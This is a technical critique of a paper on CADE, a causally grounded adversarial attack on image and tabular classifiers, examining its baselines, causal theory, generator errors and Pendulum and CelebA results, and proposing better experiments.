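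A fair comparison should include an undefended victim and, ideally, one trained on examples from the unrestricted attack. When the victim is defended, pixel attacks should use a defended surrogate, since Fenaux and colleagues found that undefended surrogates make these attacks look weaker than they are. Cai and colleagues used only undefended surrogates.

The choice of baseline can bias a transfer test even when the victim has no defence. *TREND* (2020) reports that the Carlini-Wagner attack transfers poorly when its confidence parameter is zero. Raising the parameter to 30 improved transfer but made the changes larger. Cai and colleagues set it to zero, and on CelebA the attack's success rate fell from 100% on the ResNet-50 to 0.8% on the undefended VGG-16.

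Their baselines also left out MI-FGSM, DIM and the many later attacks based on them, although these methods transfer much better. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, GRA, which adjusts its gradients using nearby points, fooled the vision transformer ViT 46.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the repeated gradient-sign attack. A new attack with a 30% success rate would succeed four times as often as the gradient-sign attack but clearly less often than GRA.

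### The case for norm-bounded baselines

Norm-bounded attacks are still worth including. A pixel budget of 8/255 permits the same changes in every laboratory, while a latent budget depends on one trained generator and may permit different changes if somebody retrains it. Publishing the generator's weights largely solves this problem, and the results of pixel attacks can also vary widely between implementations. Pixel budgets also allow mathematical proofs of robustness, though few models have a useful one.

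Norm-bounded baselines also require less computation. Dai and colleagues put the computation needed to generate images with DiffAttack, a diffusion-based attack, at about ten times that of an ordinary transfer attack. A baseline that needs less computation lets researchers test more victim and surrogate models, though this is of little use if the baseline makes changes that no real attacker would choose.

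Cai and colleagues' main objection to norm-bounded attacks is that attackers often can't alter a model's digital input, which makes pixel changes impractical. This is a good reason to study changes to objects and scenes, but CADE's image attack also produces a digital file. Cai and colleagues leave physical tests to future work, so their experiments don't show that CADE is any more practical. Another objection is that adversarial training, certified defences and image filters often stop norm-bounded attacks, so a model's resistance to these attacks is weak evidence that it will resist other changes. This is a reason to add other attacks while keeping the pixel ones.

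Norm-bounded attacks work best as a fixed reference point for checking whether a victim model is unusually fragile and whether its defence works as intended. An unrestricted attack has to be compared with other unrestricted attacks to show that it is good of its kind, because beating norm-bounded attacks doesn't establish this.

### When an attack is competitive

"Competitive" should mean that an attack is worse than the best suitable baseline by no more than a small margin, which the researcher chose beforehand. The attack has to stay within this margin on success and, where the threat model requires it, on realism.

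Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and both attacks run on the same 1,000 images. The new attack alone succeeds on 60 images and the baseline alone on 80. The new attack is 2 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.3 ahead, so it is competitive because the whole interval is within the margin. With 200 images and counts of 12 and 16, it is still 2 points behind, but the interval runs from 7.2 behind to 3.2 ahead. That interval extends past the margin, so the smaller study doesn't show that the attack is competitive.

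Two attacks that both succeed almost every time will pass this test easily, so it needs budgets or victims that leave room for failure. The other requirements depend on the attacker:

| | White-box | Transfer | Random intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | AutoAttack, and the best unrestricted attack that makes similar changes | The strongest transfer attacks, with defended and undefended surrogates | Other random changes, such as rotations or colour shifts |
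| Control | Reconstruction, and random search with equal computation | Reconstruction, and one random draw from the same permitted changes | Reconstruction |
| Matched quantity | Realism, computation and tuning | Realism, surrogates, computation and tuning | Realism and number of draws |
| Uncertainty | Paired interval over images | Paired interval over images, and the spread across pairs of models | Paired interval over images, and the spread across repeated draws |

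Random interventions given the same number of draws can still differ in the knowledge they require. Random CADE needs a causal graph and a trained generator, while rotating an image requires neither.

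## Attacks that follow cause and effect

CADE's causal graph records which quantities affect which others. The attack uses the graph to identify which variables an attacker can change without changing the correct answer, and what else has to change with them.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model gives each variable an equation of the form

x_i = f_i(Pa_i, u_i),

where Pa_i stands for the variable's direct causes, called its parents, and u_i is a noise term for everything the model leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another, and no variable can cause itself, even indirectly.

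Cai and colleagues give no graph for their loan example, but in a simplified one the target y could be whether an applicant can keep up with repayments.

- Income and debt are parents of y, because they affect whether the applicant can pay.
- The credit score is a child of y, because people who can't keep up miss payments and their scores fall.
- The length of the credit history is a co-parent of y. It also affects the credit score, but not the applicant's ability to pay.

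The parents, children and co-parents of y make up its Markov blanket. A lender who knows everything in the blanket learns nothing more about y from any other variable. The debt-to-income ratio is outside the blanket here, because the lender can calculate it from income and debt.

A perturbation changes one feature and holds the others fixed, while an intervention also updates the features that the change affects. For example, if an attacker lengthens a credit history by intervention, the credit score rises too, but with a perturbation it stays the same. Intervening on the score doesn't change the history, because the history affects the score and not the other way around.

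Cai and colleagues rule out interventions on y and its parents, because these can change the correct answer. That rule excludes their own motivating example, a change of income, if earning more helps people repay. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) similarly divides the ways people adapt to a classifier into effort spent on causes of the outcome (improvement) and effort spent on features that change only the prediction (gaming).

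### A linear example

Cai and colleagues illustrate the weakness they exploit with a linear model. With particular numbers filled in, it is

x₁ = u₁

y = 2x₁ + u_y

x₃ = u₃

x₂ = 3x₃ + y + u₂,

where every noise term has a variance of 1. x₁ is the parent of y, x₂ the child and x₃ the co-parent. A linear regression fitted to enough of this data predicts

ŷ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1.5x₃.

These weights arise because the data contain two independent estimates of y. One is 2x₁, which is off by u_y, and the other is x₂ − 3x₃, which is off by u₂. Both errors have the same variance, so the best prediction is the average of the two estimates.

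The table shows three ways to attack this regression. The true y is the same in all of them.

| Change | Change in x₂ | Change in x₃ | Shift in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the child by 2 | +2 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Raise the co-parent by 2 and update the child | +6 | +2 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Raise the co-parent by 2 and freeze the child | 0 | +2 | −1.5 × 2 = −3 |

Perturbing the co-parent alone does the most damage, but it produces an improbable example. For x₂ to stay the same while x₃ rises by 2, the noise term u₂ would have to fall by 6, or six standard deviations. Holding x₂ at its old value amounts to a second intervention. An attacker who can type any numbers into a form can do this, and would only weaken the attack by respecting cause and effect. The causal approach makes sense when the attacker can't control the effects, or when the target system checks that the numbers are consistent.

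A developer has a good reason to use the child despite this weakness, because the regression's mean squared error on ordinary data is 0.5, half that of a predictor that uses only the parent. Raising the child by η adds (η/2)² to this error, so the parent-only predictor is better once η exceeds about 1.4. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes the same trade-off under random interventions. The ordinary regressor did better when interventions were weak, but its worst-case performance worsened rapidly as they grew stronger, while a regressor that used only the parents stayed stable.

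### Where to attack

Cai and colleagues generalise the linear example in three propositions about p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, which a classifier learns to approximate.

p(y | x) depends only on the Markov blanket of y (Proposition 1). The joint probability in a causal model is the product of p(x_i | Pa_i) over all variables. When we condition on x, every factor that doesn't contain y appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The remaining factors are those of y and its children, which contain only y and the variables in its blanket.

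By Proposition 2, intervening on a child of y changes p(y | x), but intervening on a co-parent that isn't also a child does not. An intervention on a child replaces its factor with one that doesn't depend on y, so the child's value no longer carries information about y, and a classifier that still relies on it will make errors. A co-parent's factor doesn't contain y, so it cancels out of p(y | x) whether or not the attacker replaces it.

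This result is about probabilities and doesn't determine how far any one prediction will move. If the child in the linear example had a noise variance of 9 instead of 1, its weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and raising the child's value by 2 would shift the prediction by only 0.2. The proposition also doesn't guarantee that co-parents are harmless in practice. A neural network approximates p(y | x) well only near its training data, so an unusual co-parent value may still cause a wrong prediction.

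Proposition 3 covers images, where the attacker changes latent variables z, such as the angle of the light, and a generating process turns them into pixels. The target y is one of these variables, and since all of them affect the image, every other one is a co-parent of y. According to the proposition, an intervention can change p(y | x) only if it changes the joint distribution of z. This is because p(y | x) depends only on that distribution and on the process that turns z into an image, which stays the same.

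The converse isn't guaranteed, but Cai and colleagues argue that it fails only in special cases with probability zero. This overlooks images that show y unambiguously, for which p(y | x) gives the correct label a probability of 1 however the other variables are distributed. In one of their illustrations, a network mistakes a car in space for a satellite. The car is still visibly a car, so the error comes from the network's reliance on the background rather than a change in the true probabilities. People must still be able to recognise the correct label in an adversarial image, and for such images Proposition 3 is little help in choosing which variables to change.

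### How to attack

CADE uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step procedure for working out what would have happened to one particular example. Suppose in the linear example x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5, x₃ = 1 and y = 3, and the attacker wants to raise x₃ to 3.

1. Abduction recovers the noise terms from the original example. Here u₂ = 5 − 3 × 1 − 3 = −1.
2. Action sets the chosen variable to its new value, x₃ = 3.
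3. Prediction recomputes the effects with the original noise, so x₂ = 3 × 3 + 3 − 1 = 11.

The regression predicts 2 before and after. Keeping u₂ at −1 preserves what is particular to this example, whereas drawing a new value would describe a different individual.

For nonlinear data, Cai and colleagues use the model f(x) = Aᵀf(x) + u, where f transforms each variable separately and A contains the strengths of the causal links. Abduction gives u = (I − Aᵀ)f(x). The other two steps use a mask m, which is 1 for the variables the attacker sets and 0 for the rest. If x′ is the input with the new values in place, the update is

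x_adv = f⁻¹(m ⊙ f(x′) + (1 − m) ⊙ (Aᵀf(x′) + u)),

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. Variables that the attacker set keep their new values, and all others take the value implied by their parents and their original noise. The mask avoids inverting the matrix I − Aᵀ, which would add error and computation. Each pass carries a change across one causal link, so CADE repeats the update as many times as the graph has levels.

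The white-box version runs this update inside a gradient search similar to PGD. Each step moves only the chosen variables, then updates their effects. CADE applies the budget before this update, so the effects can move further than the chosen variables. With a budget of 2 on x₃, x₂ can move by 6. The gradient in the published algorithm also leaves out these effects. In the linear example, it would push x₃ as far as the budget allows because x₃ has a weight of −1.5, even though the update then cancels the resulting shift in the model's output.

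For images, CADE applies the same steps to the latent variables. The transfer version runs this search on a surrogate model. The random version replaces the search with random changes, but still updates the variables they affect.

### The SynMeasurement test

Cai and colleagues tested their theory on SynMeasurement, a synthetic dataset with a numeric target. They attacked a linear regression and a small neural network, each trained with and without adversarial training, and measured the root mean squared error. Each equation below also has its own noise term with a variance of 1.

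- Ancestor: A is pure noise.
- Parents: P₁ = A and P₂ = A.
- Target: y = P₁ + P₂.
- Co-parent: CP is pure noise.
- Children: C₁ = CP + 4y and C₂ = C₁ + y.
- Descendant: D = C₁ + C₂.

Cai and colleagues don't calculate how an ideal predictor would respond to the attacks, but it follows from these equations. The predictor has three independent sources of information about y. P₁ + P₂ equals y up to noise, C₁ − CP equals 4y plus noise, and C₂ − C₁ equals y plus noise. Weighting each by its precision gives

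ŷ = [P₁ + P₂ + 4(C₁ − CP) + (C₂ − C₁)] / (1 + 16 + 1)

= (P₁ + P₂ − 4CP + 3C₁ + C₂) / 18.

D has no weight because it adds nothing once C₁ and C₂ are known. The table shows how much the prediction changes when an attacker raises each variable by 1.

| Variable raised | Intervention | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| CP | 0 | −4/18 |
| C₁ | 4/18 | 3/18 |
| C₁ and C₂ | 4/18 | 4/18 |

An intervention on C₁ moves the prediction further than perturbing C₁ alone, because C₂ also rises, which looks like further evidence of the change. An intervention of one standard deviation of C₁ (10.7) moves the prediction by 2.4, about ten times the predictor's typical error on ordinary data.

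The published error curves mostly agree with this calculation. Interventions on the co-parent had no effect, and interventions on C₁ caused more error than perturbations of C₁. Intervening on C₁ alone was nearly as effective as intervening on both children, which the calculation also predicts once we account for the budgets being proportional to each variable's range. C₂'s standard deviation is about 1.25 times C₁'s. If their ranges have the same ratio, the strongest attack on both children moves the prediction only 6% further than the intervention on C₁ alone.

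Cai and colleagues report that intervening on both children also caused more error than perturbing both, which Proposition 2 can't explain. The two attacks differ only in D, which an ideal predictor ignores. The victim models may have put some weight on D, perhaps because adversarial training encouraged them to rely on more features. If so, the gap is a property of the fitted models.

Cai and colleagues suggest that following cause and effect can give better attacks with less effort, because effects left unchanged work against a perturbation. Whether they do depends on the equations. If C₂ were C₁ − y instead of C₁ + y, the ideal weights would be 5/18 on C₁ and −1/18 on C₂. Perturbing C₁ alone by 1 would then shift the prediction by 5/18, while an intervention raising C₁ by 1 would shift it by only 4/18, because C₂ would also rise by 1.

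### Whether anyone knows the graph

The equations for SynMeasurement and Pendulum are known because people wrote them. For the CelebA faces, Cai and colleagues took a graph from *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which also introduced DEAR, the image generator used in CADE. DEAR needs some images with labelled factors, but about 100 can be enough. It also needs a graph that includes every true causal link, or at least the causal order of the factors, from which it can learn which links matter.

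Observational data alone often can't identify the right causal graph. Suppose x has a variance of 1, and z equals x plus noise with a variance of 1. The opposite model, in which z has a variance of 2 and x equals z/2 plus noise with a variance of 0.5, produces the same distribution of data if all the noise is Gaussian. But raising x by 2 raises z by 2 in the first model and leaves z unchanged in the second.

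*Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) proposes to test causal models by choosing an intervention and training a critic to tell the model's samples from those of the real system under the same intervention. This could work for the pendulum, which has a simulator. It is much harder for faces, because nobody can change a person's age at will and photograph the result.

Mistakes in the graph can make an attack look stronger than it is. In the linear example, an attacker who leaves out the link from x₃ to x₂ turns an intervention with no effect into a perturbation that shifts the prediction by −3. An attacker who includes the link but estimates its strength as 2 instead of 3 gets a shift of −1. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining the causal process is an open problem and plan to study attacks with partial knowledge of it.

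### Whether the label survives

Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes a lender whose model has learned that people with more pets are more likely to repay. An applicant who claims two extra pets gets the loan but is no better able to repay it. The same optimisation can produce a counterfactual explanation, such as that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's salary had been 5,000 euros higher and they had one fewer loan. Freiesleben points out that an explanation needs only a different output, while an adversarial example needs a wrong one. An example that follows a causal model is counterfactual in Pearl's sense, but the classifier's new answer may still be correct.

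Whether an applicant can repay is a fact about the applicant, but labels for photographs are less fixed because people assign them by looking at the picture. Shen and colleagues define the factor "young" as the probability that a face receives that label given the image. Changing a visible effect of age, such as a receding hairline, can therefore change the target. If 90% of people would call the original face young but only 40% would call the edited one young, the correct label has changed, even though the causal graph treats y as fixed. Cai and colleagues didn't ask people to label the edited faces.

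The pendulum's angle is objective, and moving the shadow doesn't change it. But the classifier sorts a 45-degree range into 50 classes, each 0.9 degrees wide, so the correct class changes if the generator accidentally turns the pendulum by one degree.

### Whether the generator changes only what it should

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives three tests for image generators from Pearl's definition of a counterfactual:

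- Composition: setting a variable to the value it already has should change nothing.
- Effectiveness: setting a variable to a new value should give it that value.
- Reversibility: for image generators, researchers usually check that undoing a change restores the original image.

The composition test is the same as a reconstruction control. Passing it isn't enough, because a generator that always returns the original image gets a perfect score for composition and reversibility, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out. Effectiveness is harder to measure. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that measuring it ideally requires an oracle, and that researchers use a trained predictor instead. Such a predictor is a weak check on an attack, because changes that fool the attacked model may also fool a predictor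 trained on the same images. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) adds a test of minimality, which checks whether anything other than the requested attribute has changed.

Recent generators can badly fail to keep fixed the attributes that an edit should leave alone. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studied diffusion models that strengthen an edit by amplifying all the attributes supplied to the model, including those that should stay fixed. In one example, adding a smile also made the person look older and gave them glasses. If an attack on an age classifier used such an image, the answer "not young" might be correct but still count as a successful attack.

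Xia and colleagues address this by strengthening only the attributes that the intervention should affect. They measured unwanted changes by how much more strongly a separate classifier detected the other attributes. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, this score rose by 5.7 to 10.7 points with three other methods but by 0.6 with theirs. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) also separates the attributes, and reduces the error in controlling Pendulum images by up to 91%. Both methods could improve on CADE's generator but still rely on researchers to specify the causal structure.

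CADE's generator isn't a diffusion model and may have different faults. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned its encoder to reduce reconstruction errors, but they report no reconstruction control. Their results suggest that one is necessary. Random changes to the light angle fooled the classifier more than half the time when the learned generator produced the images, but almost never when the simulator redrew the scene.

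### Newer counterfactual tests

Several recent methods combine counterfactuals with adversarial search to explain classifiers. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) searches a generator's latent space for changes that alter a prediction. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) adds causal guidance to such a search. These methods don't solve CADE's label problem because, as Freiesleben's distinction implies, a good counterfactual explanation may change the input's correct label.

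Tests in medical imaging are closer to CADE's random and white-box attacks. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) generated 16 versions of each chest X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages, while keeping the disease fixed. They measured how well a classifier detected fluid around the lungs. Its average loss was 0.444 on the original images, 0.594 over all the generated versions and 1.852 on the worst version for each patient. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 55% and 16% for the correct answer. Averaging over the versions resembles a random intervention, and taking the worst version resembles a white-box attack limited to 16 choices.

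Ibrahim and colleagues compare the generated images with originals rather than reconstructions, so the generator may have caused some of the increase. They also report a flip rate, the share of interventions that change the classifier's decision. It was 14.3% for a classifier trained on one hospital dataset and tested on another. Unlike an attack success rate, the flip rate also counts changes from a wrong answer to the right one.

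In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one make of scanner, then tested them on real images from another make and on counterfactual images generated to imitate it. The changes in performance on the two sets had a correlation of 0.93 across 18 results, compared with 0.30 for the best simple perturbation, sharpening the image. For counterfactual images, the correlation was 0.85 for changes in the patient's recorded sex and 0.69 for scanner changes in mammograms, where they understated the loss of performance.

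This comparison is better evidence than a predictor's output because it uses real images, but it has limits. The generator's training data included images from the target scanners, and Stammel and colleagues assumed a simple graph in which scanner and sex affect the image but not each other. The comparison also measures average performance under a fixed intervention, while a white-box attacker searches for settings that cause errors. At some of those settings, the generator may produce an incorrect image. A generator that is accurate on average can therefore still produce many false successes under attack, and researchers can detect them only by checking the successful examples.

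## What the CADE results show under each attacker

Cai and colleagues ran CADE's image attack against four victims on each dataset: a ResNet-50, a VGG-16 and an adversarially trained version of each. The adversarial training used ten-step PGD examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on Pendulum and 4/255 on CelebA. The two undefended networks also served as surrogates.

The Pendulum scenes follow a simulator from *CausalVAE* (2020). The angles of the pendulum and the light determine the length and position of the shadow. The target is the pendulum's angle, so the two shadow variables are its children and the light angle is their other parent. CADE changes either one of these three variables or all three. On CelebA, where the target is "young", CADE changes gender, receding hairline, make-up, chubbiness and bags under the eyes.

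The six baselines are PGD, the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 versions of APGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the recolouring attacks SAE and ACE. PGD and the ℓ∞ version of APGD have a budget of 8/255. The ℓ1 version of APGD has a budget of 12, enough to move 12 colour values across their whole scale.

CADE can move each latent variable by up to 30% of its range on Pendulum and 70% on CelebA. The CelebA limit is very loose, because a variable in the middle 40% of its range can reach any other value in it. The published algorithm limits only the size of the change, so a variable can also leave its range. If a variable's values are evenly spread, raising them all by 30% of the range puts the variable out of range in 30% of the images.

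The next two tables give success rates with the ResNet-50 as surrogate, so the first column is white-box. The random attacks use no surrogate. This is Pendulum:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Defended ResNet-50 | Defended VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| APGD, ℓ1 | 100% | 55.8% | 57.2% | 47.3% |
| SAE | 100% | 83.5% | 37.2% | 46.0% |
| CADE, light angle | 75.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
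| CADE, shadow length | 98.6% | 98.9% | 96.3% | 98.9% |
| CADE, shadow position | 95.0% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| CADE, all three | 99.4% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Random, light angle | 57.7% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| Random, shadow length | 84.2% | 81.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Random, shadow position | 72.2% | 72.1% | 74.6% | 70.2% |
| Random, all three | 87.6% | 86.8% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

And this is CelebA:

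| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Defended ResNet-50 | Defended VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 51.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| SAE | 77.0% | 16.9% | 24.1% | 19.5% |
| ACE | 99.8% | 15.3% | 21.7% | 18.3% |
| CADE | 75.8% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 47.2% |
| Random CADE | 25.9% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 25.0% |

### White-box: saturated on one dataset, last on the other

On Pendulum, all six baselines fool the undefended ResNet-50 every time, and CADE fools it 99.4% of the time. This difference is negligible, and the test is too easy to rank the attacks.

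On CelebA, CADE has the lowest white-box success rate of the seven attacks. It is just behind SAE on the ResNet-50, and on the VGG-16 it reaches 80.6% while every baseline exceeds 90%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the causal graph for faces is incomplete, which limits what the attack can change. This is plausible, because CADE adjusts only five numbers, while PGD can adjust all 12,288 colour values of a 64-by-64 image. In the design that Shen and colleagues published, the generator's code for a face has 100 numbers. Attacking the 94 that remain after excluding CADE's five and "young" would show how much the missing factors matter.

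The Pendulum results also fail the order test for one victim. When CADE changes the light angle using the VGG-16's own gradients, it fools the VGG-16 on 75.5% of images, but images made on the ResNet-50 fool it on 76.8%. For shadow length, the rates are 97.9% with the VGG-16's own gradients and 98.9% with images made on the ResNet-50. These differences are small and could be noise, but the results suggest that much of the success on Pendulum depends little on the victim's gradients.

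### Transfer: first among baselines that rarely transfer

CADE has the highest transfer rate against every victim on both datasets, if it changes all three variables on Pendulum. Its lead on Pendulum is large. Against the undefended VGG-16, its transfer rate is 98.9%, compared with 83.5% for SAE and 0.8% for PGD.

None of the six baselines was designed mainly for transfer. Cai and colleagues cite NCF, a recolouring attack aimed at black-box models, but did not run it, and they also left out the momentum and input-transformation attacks. The results therefore show that CADE transfers better than these six attacks in these settings, but not that it is competitive with good transfer attacks.

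PGD's 0.8% also understates what pixel attacks can do on Pendulum. The ℓ1 version of APGD, which concentrates its change in a few values, reaches 55.8% on the same victim and 57.2% on the defended ResNet-50. It fools the undefended ResNet-50 on 78.7% of images when the VGG-16 is the surrogate.

PGD's step size also changed between datasets, from 0.01 on Pendulum to 0.05 on CelebA, where the whole budget is only about 0.031. Each CelebA step can therefore overshoot the limit and get cut back to it, which makes the run resemble a series of one-step attacks. One-step attacks sometimes transfer better than finely tuned ones, so this may partly explain why PGD's transfer rate rises from 0.8% on Pendulum to 51.2% on CelebA. The two tasks are also very different, and nobody has separated the effect of the task from that of the step size.

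On CelebA, CADE's success rate against the undefended VGG-16 is 1.5 points higher than PGD's. The paper doesn't report how many images this covers. If the two attacks succeeded independently on 1,000 images, they would disagree on about 500 of them, and a difference of 15 successes could easily be chance. On all 19,962 faces in the test set that Shen and colleagues used, a 1.5-point difference would be about three standard errors. Both success rates are also close to 50%, the error rate of a two-class model that guesses.

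CADE's lead is clearer on the defended models, where its success rate on CelebA is roughly twice that of the best baseline. But Cai and colleagues tested the defended models only with transfer and random-intervention attacks. A white-box PGD attack on these models might succeed far more often than the 0.2% to 0.5% in the tables, so those figures don't measure the models' robustness to pixel changes. They also don't show the worst CADE could do to these models. The paper doesn't report the defended models' accuracy on unaltered images.

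### Random: no competitor

The abstract describes CADE as competitive under random intervention, but the introduction's term, "non-trivial", fits the evidence better because the results include no other random attack for comparison. The baselines' transfer rates can't substitute for that comparison.

A random shift in hue would have been an easy baseline for both datasets. Random rotation would suit the faces but not the pendulum, since rotating the image changes the correct answer. The paper also doesn't specify whether these rows come from added noise or new values, what distribution the changes follow, or how many random draws were made for each image.

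The CelebA rate of about 26% is also hard to interpret because a generator that smoothed wrinkles and made everyone look young could produce a similar rate. If a quarter of the faces were not young, such a generator would cause an error rate of 25% on all four victims, whatever factors the attacker changed. Separate success rates for young and older faces would show whether this happened.

### The light-angle test

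When CADE moves the light and updates the shadow to match, the random version fools the classifiers 58% to 59% of the time and the gradient-guided version about 75%. The picture is still physically consistent, and according to Cai and colleagues' theory, such a change to a co-parent should do little harm. One of the paper's illustrations shows a light-angle attack that fails to fool the model, though most of these attacks succeed in the paper's table.

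An appendix repeats the random test with images from the simulator instead of the learned generator. Each variable gets uniform noise within the budget, clipped to its valid range. Changes to the light angle now almost never fool the classifier, while changes to the shadow's length, its position or all three variables still do.

Cai and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher rates with the generator: CADE uses gradients to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, and a classifier trained on perfect pictures makes mistakes on imperfect generated ones. The first can't explain the results for random attacks, which use no gradients. It could account for at most the rise from 58% to about 75%. Generator error is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the successes, and it could arise in three ways.

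The generator may turn the pendulum into a neighbouring class, and a correct answer for the turned picture would then count as a successful attack. Each class is only 0.9 degrees wide, so if the generator turns every pendulum by 0.52 degrees, 0.52/0.9 = 58% of them change class. The pictures span roughly 20 of the simulator's length units and the pendulum is 9.5 units long, so turning it by one class width moves its tip by about half a pixel.

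**The generator may add artifacts that confuse the classifier.** Shen and colleagues' design compresses a Pendulum image into six numbers and adds random noise inside the generator's layers. Even when the pendulum is in the right place, the image may differ from anything the classifier saw in training.

**The generator may draw the wrong shadow.** With a light angle l and a pendulum angle a, the simulator's equations simplify to

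shadow length = 9.5 · cos(l − a) / sin l.

Moving the light from 90 to 45 degrees lengthens the shadow by 9.5 units if the pendulum hangs straight down, but by 6.7 units if it is at 45 degrees. CADE's causal layer transforms each variable separately and adds up the effects of the causes. It can approximate the simulator's rule but can't match it exactly, because no such sum reproduces how the light's effect depends on the pendulum. When the resulting shadow is wrong, a harmless change to the light (the co-parent) becomes a harmful change to the shadow (a child).

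The random light-angle rates differ by only 1.3 points across the four victims, although two are defended and the architectures differ. We would expect this if the generator often changed the correct class, since all good classifiers would then "fail" on the same pictures. Shared weaknesses could have the same effect, so the similar rates are only a hint that the generator changes the class.

### The missing reconstruction control

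Cai and colleagues' algorithm already reconstructs each image before its first step, so counting how many reconstructions fool the victim model would take only one extra prediction per image.

For an attack, the essential number is the share of single reconstructions that the victim misclassifies. The usual measure of reconstruction would not be enough. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines it as the ℓ1 difference between an image and its counterfactual when nothing has changed. Turning a thin pendulum by half a pixel barely affects that difference but can change the class. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* repeats the null change several times to make a generator's faults easier to see, which would help to diagnose a gradual drift in the angle.

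If that share is R, the measured success rate is s, and every reconstruction error persists under attack, the success rate among the remaining images is

(s − R) / (1 − R).

On CelebA, CADE's result against the undefended VGG-16 is 52.7%, compared with 51.2% for PGD. The correction for R applies to CADE but not to PGD, so CADE's figure falls below PGD's if R exceeds about 3%.

A harsh assumption for Pendulum is that every random light-angle success is a reconstruction error. R would then be 57.7%, and the random attack on the ResNet-50 would still fool about 63% of the remaining images by changing the shadow's length, 34% by changing its position and 71% by changing all three variables. So generator error probably can't account for all of the attack's successes. These figures are rough, because the generator may also make new mistakes once a variable changes. The gradient-guided attack is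 especially likely to find such mistakes, since it searches for any setting that raises the loss, including one at which the generator turns the pendulum.

### What the shadow results support

The simulator test avoids these problems because it draws the pendulum at its original angle, so the correct class stays the same. Errors that follow a change to the shadow are therefore real, and they show that the classifier relies on the shadow as well as the pendulum.

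This is unsurprising given the simulator's geometry. With the light at 60 degrees and the pendulum at 20 degrees, the shadow is 8.4 units long. Moving the pendulum by one class changes that length by about 0.11 units, while a budget of 30% lets the attacker change it by 4 units. Even a classifier that gives the shadow little weight could easily choose the wrong class out of 50.

The near-zero rate for the light angle also agrees with the theory. A simpler explanation than Cai and colleagues' is that the classifier had already been trained on consistent scenes with every light angle, and the pendulum was still plainly visible. They say that these changes leave the structure of the data intact and so should have no effect under Proposition 3. But clipped noise does change the distribution of the light angle. At a budget of 30%, it puts about 15% of the lights exactly at one end of their range.

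The simulator therefore supports the advice to attack children of the target on Pendulum. It also shows that such attacks are less realistic, because a shadow of the wrong length breaks the law of projection that generated the data. A real attacker would have to hide the true shadow and paint a false one.

### Realism by illustration

Cai and colleagues support their claim of realism with pictures, which they say look reasonable compared with the noise of pixel attacks. They report no human ratings or automatic measures of image quality. Their examples include a person who looks more feminine but is still bald, a combination they think the classifier can't handle.

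Readers can't tell from a few chosen pictures how often the original label still fits. CADE may change hairlines, eye bags and make-up by 70% of their range at once, and all three affect how old someone looks. Song and colleagues, whom the CADE paper cites on imperfect generated images, had already used a suitable check. Five people labelled each image, the majority vote set the label, and raters could answer "N/A" if an image looked illegitimate or fitted no class. On ordinary handwritten digits, 99.6% of the majority votes were correct. For CelebA, they attacked a gender classifier, partly because they wanted a task raters could judge easily. Age is probably harder to judge, so CADE's faces need this check even more.

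The limits that Cai and colleagues state themselves are the need for a known causal process and the lack of physical tests.

### An experiment that would settle the claims

Pendulum is the place to start, because the simulator provides the correct answer for every scene. A decisive test would have these parts:

1. Make five requests of both the generator and the simulator, with the same images and the same random draws: no change, a new light angle, a new shadow length, a new shadow position, and all three. Clip the values to the same range in both.
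2. Measure the pendulum's angle in every generated picture with a program that fits a line to the rod, and set aside any picture whose class has changed. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* allows such hand-written programs as a check on whether a variable has its intended value.
3. Repeat the test with ten classes of 4.5 degrees. An accidental turn of half a degree would then change the class 11% of the time instead of 56%.
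4. Search the simulator's settings exhaustively for the white-box test. Trying 21 values of each of the three variables takes 9,261 pictures per image and needs no gradients.
5. Add a victim trained on scenes with random shadows. Shen and colleagues' version of Pendulum already includes 20% of such scenes. If this victim ignores the shadow, the weakness comes from the training data and is cheap to repair.

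The face images require a different comparison because no simulator can redraw them. Researchers could run CADE with its causal update, with the update switched off, and with no graph, letting the attack change every number in the code except the one for "young". Cai and colleagues compared interventions with plain perturbations only on SynMeasurement, so their image results don't show whether the graph adds anything to a good generator.

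All three versions should be tested on the same victim models, including with white-box attacks on the defended ones. The baselines should include strong transfer attacks with defended surrogates, NCF, and a single random hue shift. Raters would label the originals, the reconstructions and the successful attacks, and a SCOOTER study would measure how real these images look. With 2,000 images, if two attacks have different outcomes on half of them, the difference in their success rates would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

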